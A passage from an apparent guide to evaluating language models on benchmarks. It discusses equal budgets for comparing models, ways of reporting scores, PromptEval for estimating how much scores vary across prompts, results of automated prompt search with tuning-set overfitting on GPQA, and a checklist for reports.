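Evaluators must also decide what to hold equal when comparing models. If one model writes 20,000 tokens per answer and another writes 2,000, giving them equal numbers of prompts and attempts lets the first use ten times as many tokens, while giving them equal tokens allows it only a tenth as many attempts. Equal attempts are reasonable for comparing what models can do, and equal cost is reasonable for deciding which one to buy. The budget for each model should also specify its reasoning effort, which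 can affect scores more than the prompt does.

### Five ways to report the result

| Report | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | The model without any instruction on how to reason | The default may suit some models badly |
| Mean and spread over prompts | Typical results, and how much they depend on the prompt | Both depend on the list of prompts |
| Chosen prompt's score on new questions | What an evaluator could obtain with a given search | Imprecise on a small test |
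| Vote over prompts | Several answers combined into one | Not comparable with a single attempt |
| Score against tokens | How accuracy rises with spending | Needs many runs |

The default score takes little effort to get and is easy for others to repeat, so it is worth reporting alongside any other score. On its own, it doesn't show how much the prompt affects results.

The mean and spread do show this, but both depend on which prompts the evaluator includes. DeepSeek-R1-0528's GPQA scores with the four prompts have a mean of 80.7% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Without the direct-solution prompt, the mean would be 82.0% and the standard deviation 1.0 points. A company whose customers often ask for quick answers should include that prompt, while someone estimating the model's best performance can leave it out.

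In a vote over prompts, the model answers the question once with each prompt, and the most common answer becomes its final answer. As with the logic puzzles, evaluators can fairly test whether the variety of prompts helps by comparing this vote with one over the same number of answers to the default prompt.

Plotting score against tokens used is the most informative way to compare models that think for different lengths of time. Suppose Model A scores 70% with 2,000 tokens per question and 74% with 10,000, while Model B scores 66% and 78%. A report with only one score per model could rank either first, depending on the number of tokens allowed. The two curves would show that A is better with few tokens and B with many.

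### Estimating the spread cheaply

Evaluators can easily measure how much scores vary across four prompts, but four prompts show little about the hundreds of ways people might phrase a request. Running 100 prompts on GPQA Diamond would take 19,800 answers, even with one attempt per question. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the spread across all 100 prompts from a small fraction of those answers.

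PromptEval tries each prompt on only a few questions and then predicts the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a right answer to question i with prompt p is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_i)}}$$

where θₚ is higher for better prompts and βᵢ is higher for harder questions. If a prompt has θ = 0.5, the model has a 62% chance of solving a question with β = 0 and an 18% chance with β = 2. A program finds the values of θ and β that best fit the answers it has. It then fills in the missing combinations of prompt and question with predicted probabilities and averages them for each prompt. The result is an estimated score for every prompt, from which the evaluator can read off the median or the range that covers the middle 90%.

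On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with only as many answers as it takes to run two prompts in full. On GPQA Diamond, two full runs would give 396 answers, or about four for each of 100 prompts. A simple average of four answers has a standard error of up to 25 points, mostly because one prompt may draw easier questions than another. Their method, PromptEval, corrects for question difficulty. It can also use features of the prompts' text, so that results for one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones.

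The simple version, like the equation in Cakiroglu and colleagues' second test, assumes that a better prompt is better on every question, so it can't show whether different problems need different strategies. It works better for measuring how much wording matters within one strategy, for example by testing 25 paraphrases of each of the four prompts. The original experiments predate OpenAI's o1, so evaluators should check the predictions on a few complete runs before relying on them for reasoning models.

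### Letting a program search for the prompt

Evaluators can also have a program write and test new prompts. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine versions of this method on five tests. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts.

In each round, the model answers 20 training questions with one of the prompts found so far. It then reads several groups of three answers and writes a new prompt for each group. In most versions, the program tests each new prompt on its group's three questions. If any beat the old prompt, the best of them gets a full test on a separate tuning set. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the prompt with the highest tuning score, and the researchers run it three times on a third set of questions not used in the search. For GPQA, a full search could take about 3,800 calls to the model if one prompt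 reached the tuning stage in every round.

The version with the largest average gain showed the model only its failures. The table gives that version's scores on the final test questions (in percent) and the average changes for all nine versions (in percentage points).

| Test | Starting prompt | Failures-only search | Average change on tuning questions | Average change on final questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
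| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 67.7 | +12.7 | +15.4 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 62.7 | 70.2 | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 62.2 | +4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 37.6 | 36.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.0 | 32.3 | +10.7 | +2.9 |

The gain on LiveBench-Math is far too large to be due to chance. In the first of the three runs, the new prompt corrected 37 wrong answers and made only three right ones wrong. But the starting prompt was weak, consisting only of "Answer the given math question" and a request for concise reasoning in the right format. Thinking was off, and any response that reached the limit of 4,096 tokens counted as a failure. Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit or from writing answers in the required form. Zhou and Cheng caution that their results don't establish that the model's underlying reasoning improved.

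On GPQA, eight of the nine searches replaced the starting prompt. All eight new prompts scored 4.0 to 7.3 points higher than the starting prompt on the tuning questions, but 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on the final questions. An evaluator who reported the tuning scores would have claimed eight improvements, when probably none of the new prompts was better.

These results don't show that the new prompts did harm, either. In the first run, the failures-only prompt fixed 14 wrong answers but introduced 19 new errors, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. The eight comparisons also aren't independent, because they share the same questions and baseline.

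Scores also varied between runs of the same prompt. On LiveBench-Math, the model answered 40 of the 98 questions correctly in the first run with the starting prompt, but averaged 30 in the other two. An evaluator who ran the starting prompt only once could have misjudged any gain over it by several points.

Zhou and Cheng gave each search the same number of rounds, but some searches called the model more often than others, so their ranking of the nine versions does not control for the number of calls. Their results also cover only one small model that was not thinking at length. A reasoning model that already scores above 90% on GPQA would give such a search very few failures to work with. No version did best on all five tests, which fits the recommendation in *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) to test each change to a prompt instead of relying on universal recipes.

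### A reporting checklist

A report on a benchmark score should include:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use the score is meant to represent;
- the model version, provider, reasoning effort, temperature, token limit and tools;
- the full text of every prompt tried, including the ones rejected;
- the search budget for each model, in attempts and in tokens or money;
- which questions served for tuning and which for the final score;
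- the default prompt's score and the chosen prompt's score on the same new questions, with error ranges;
- the number of attempts per question and the method of combining them;
- how the program extracted answers, how many responses it could not read or hit the token limit, and the score before and after any repairs;
- the transcripts, unless publishing them would leak the test or reveal dangerous information.
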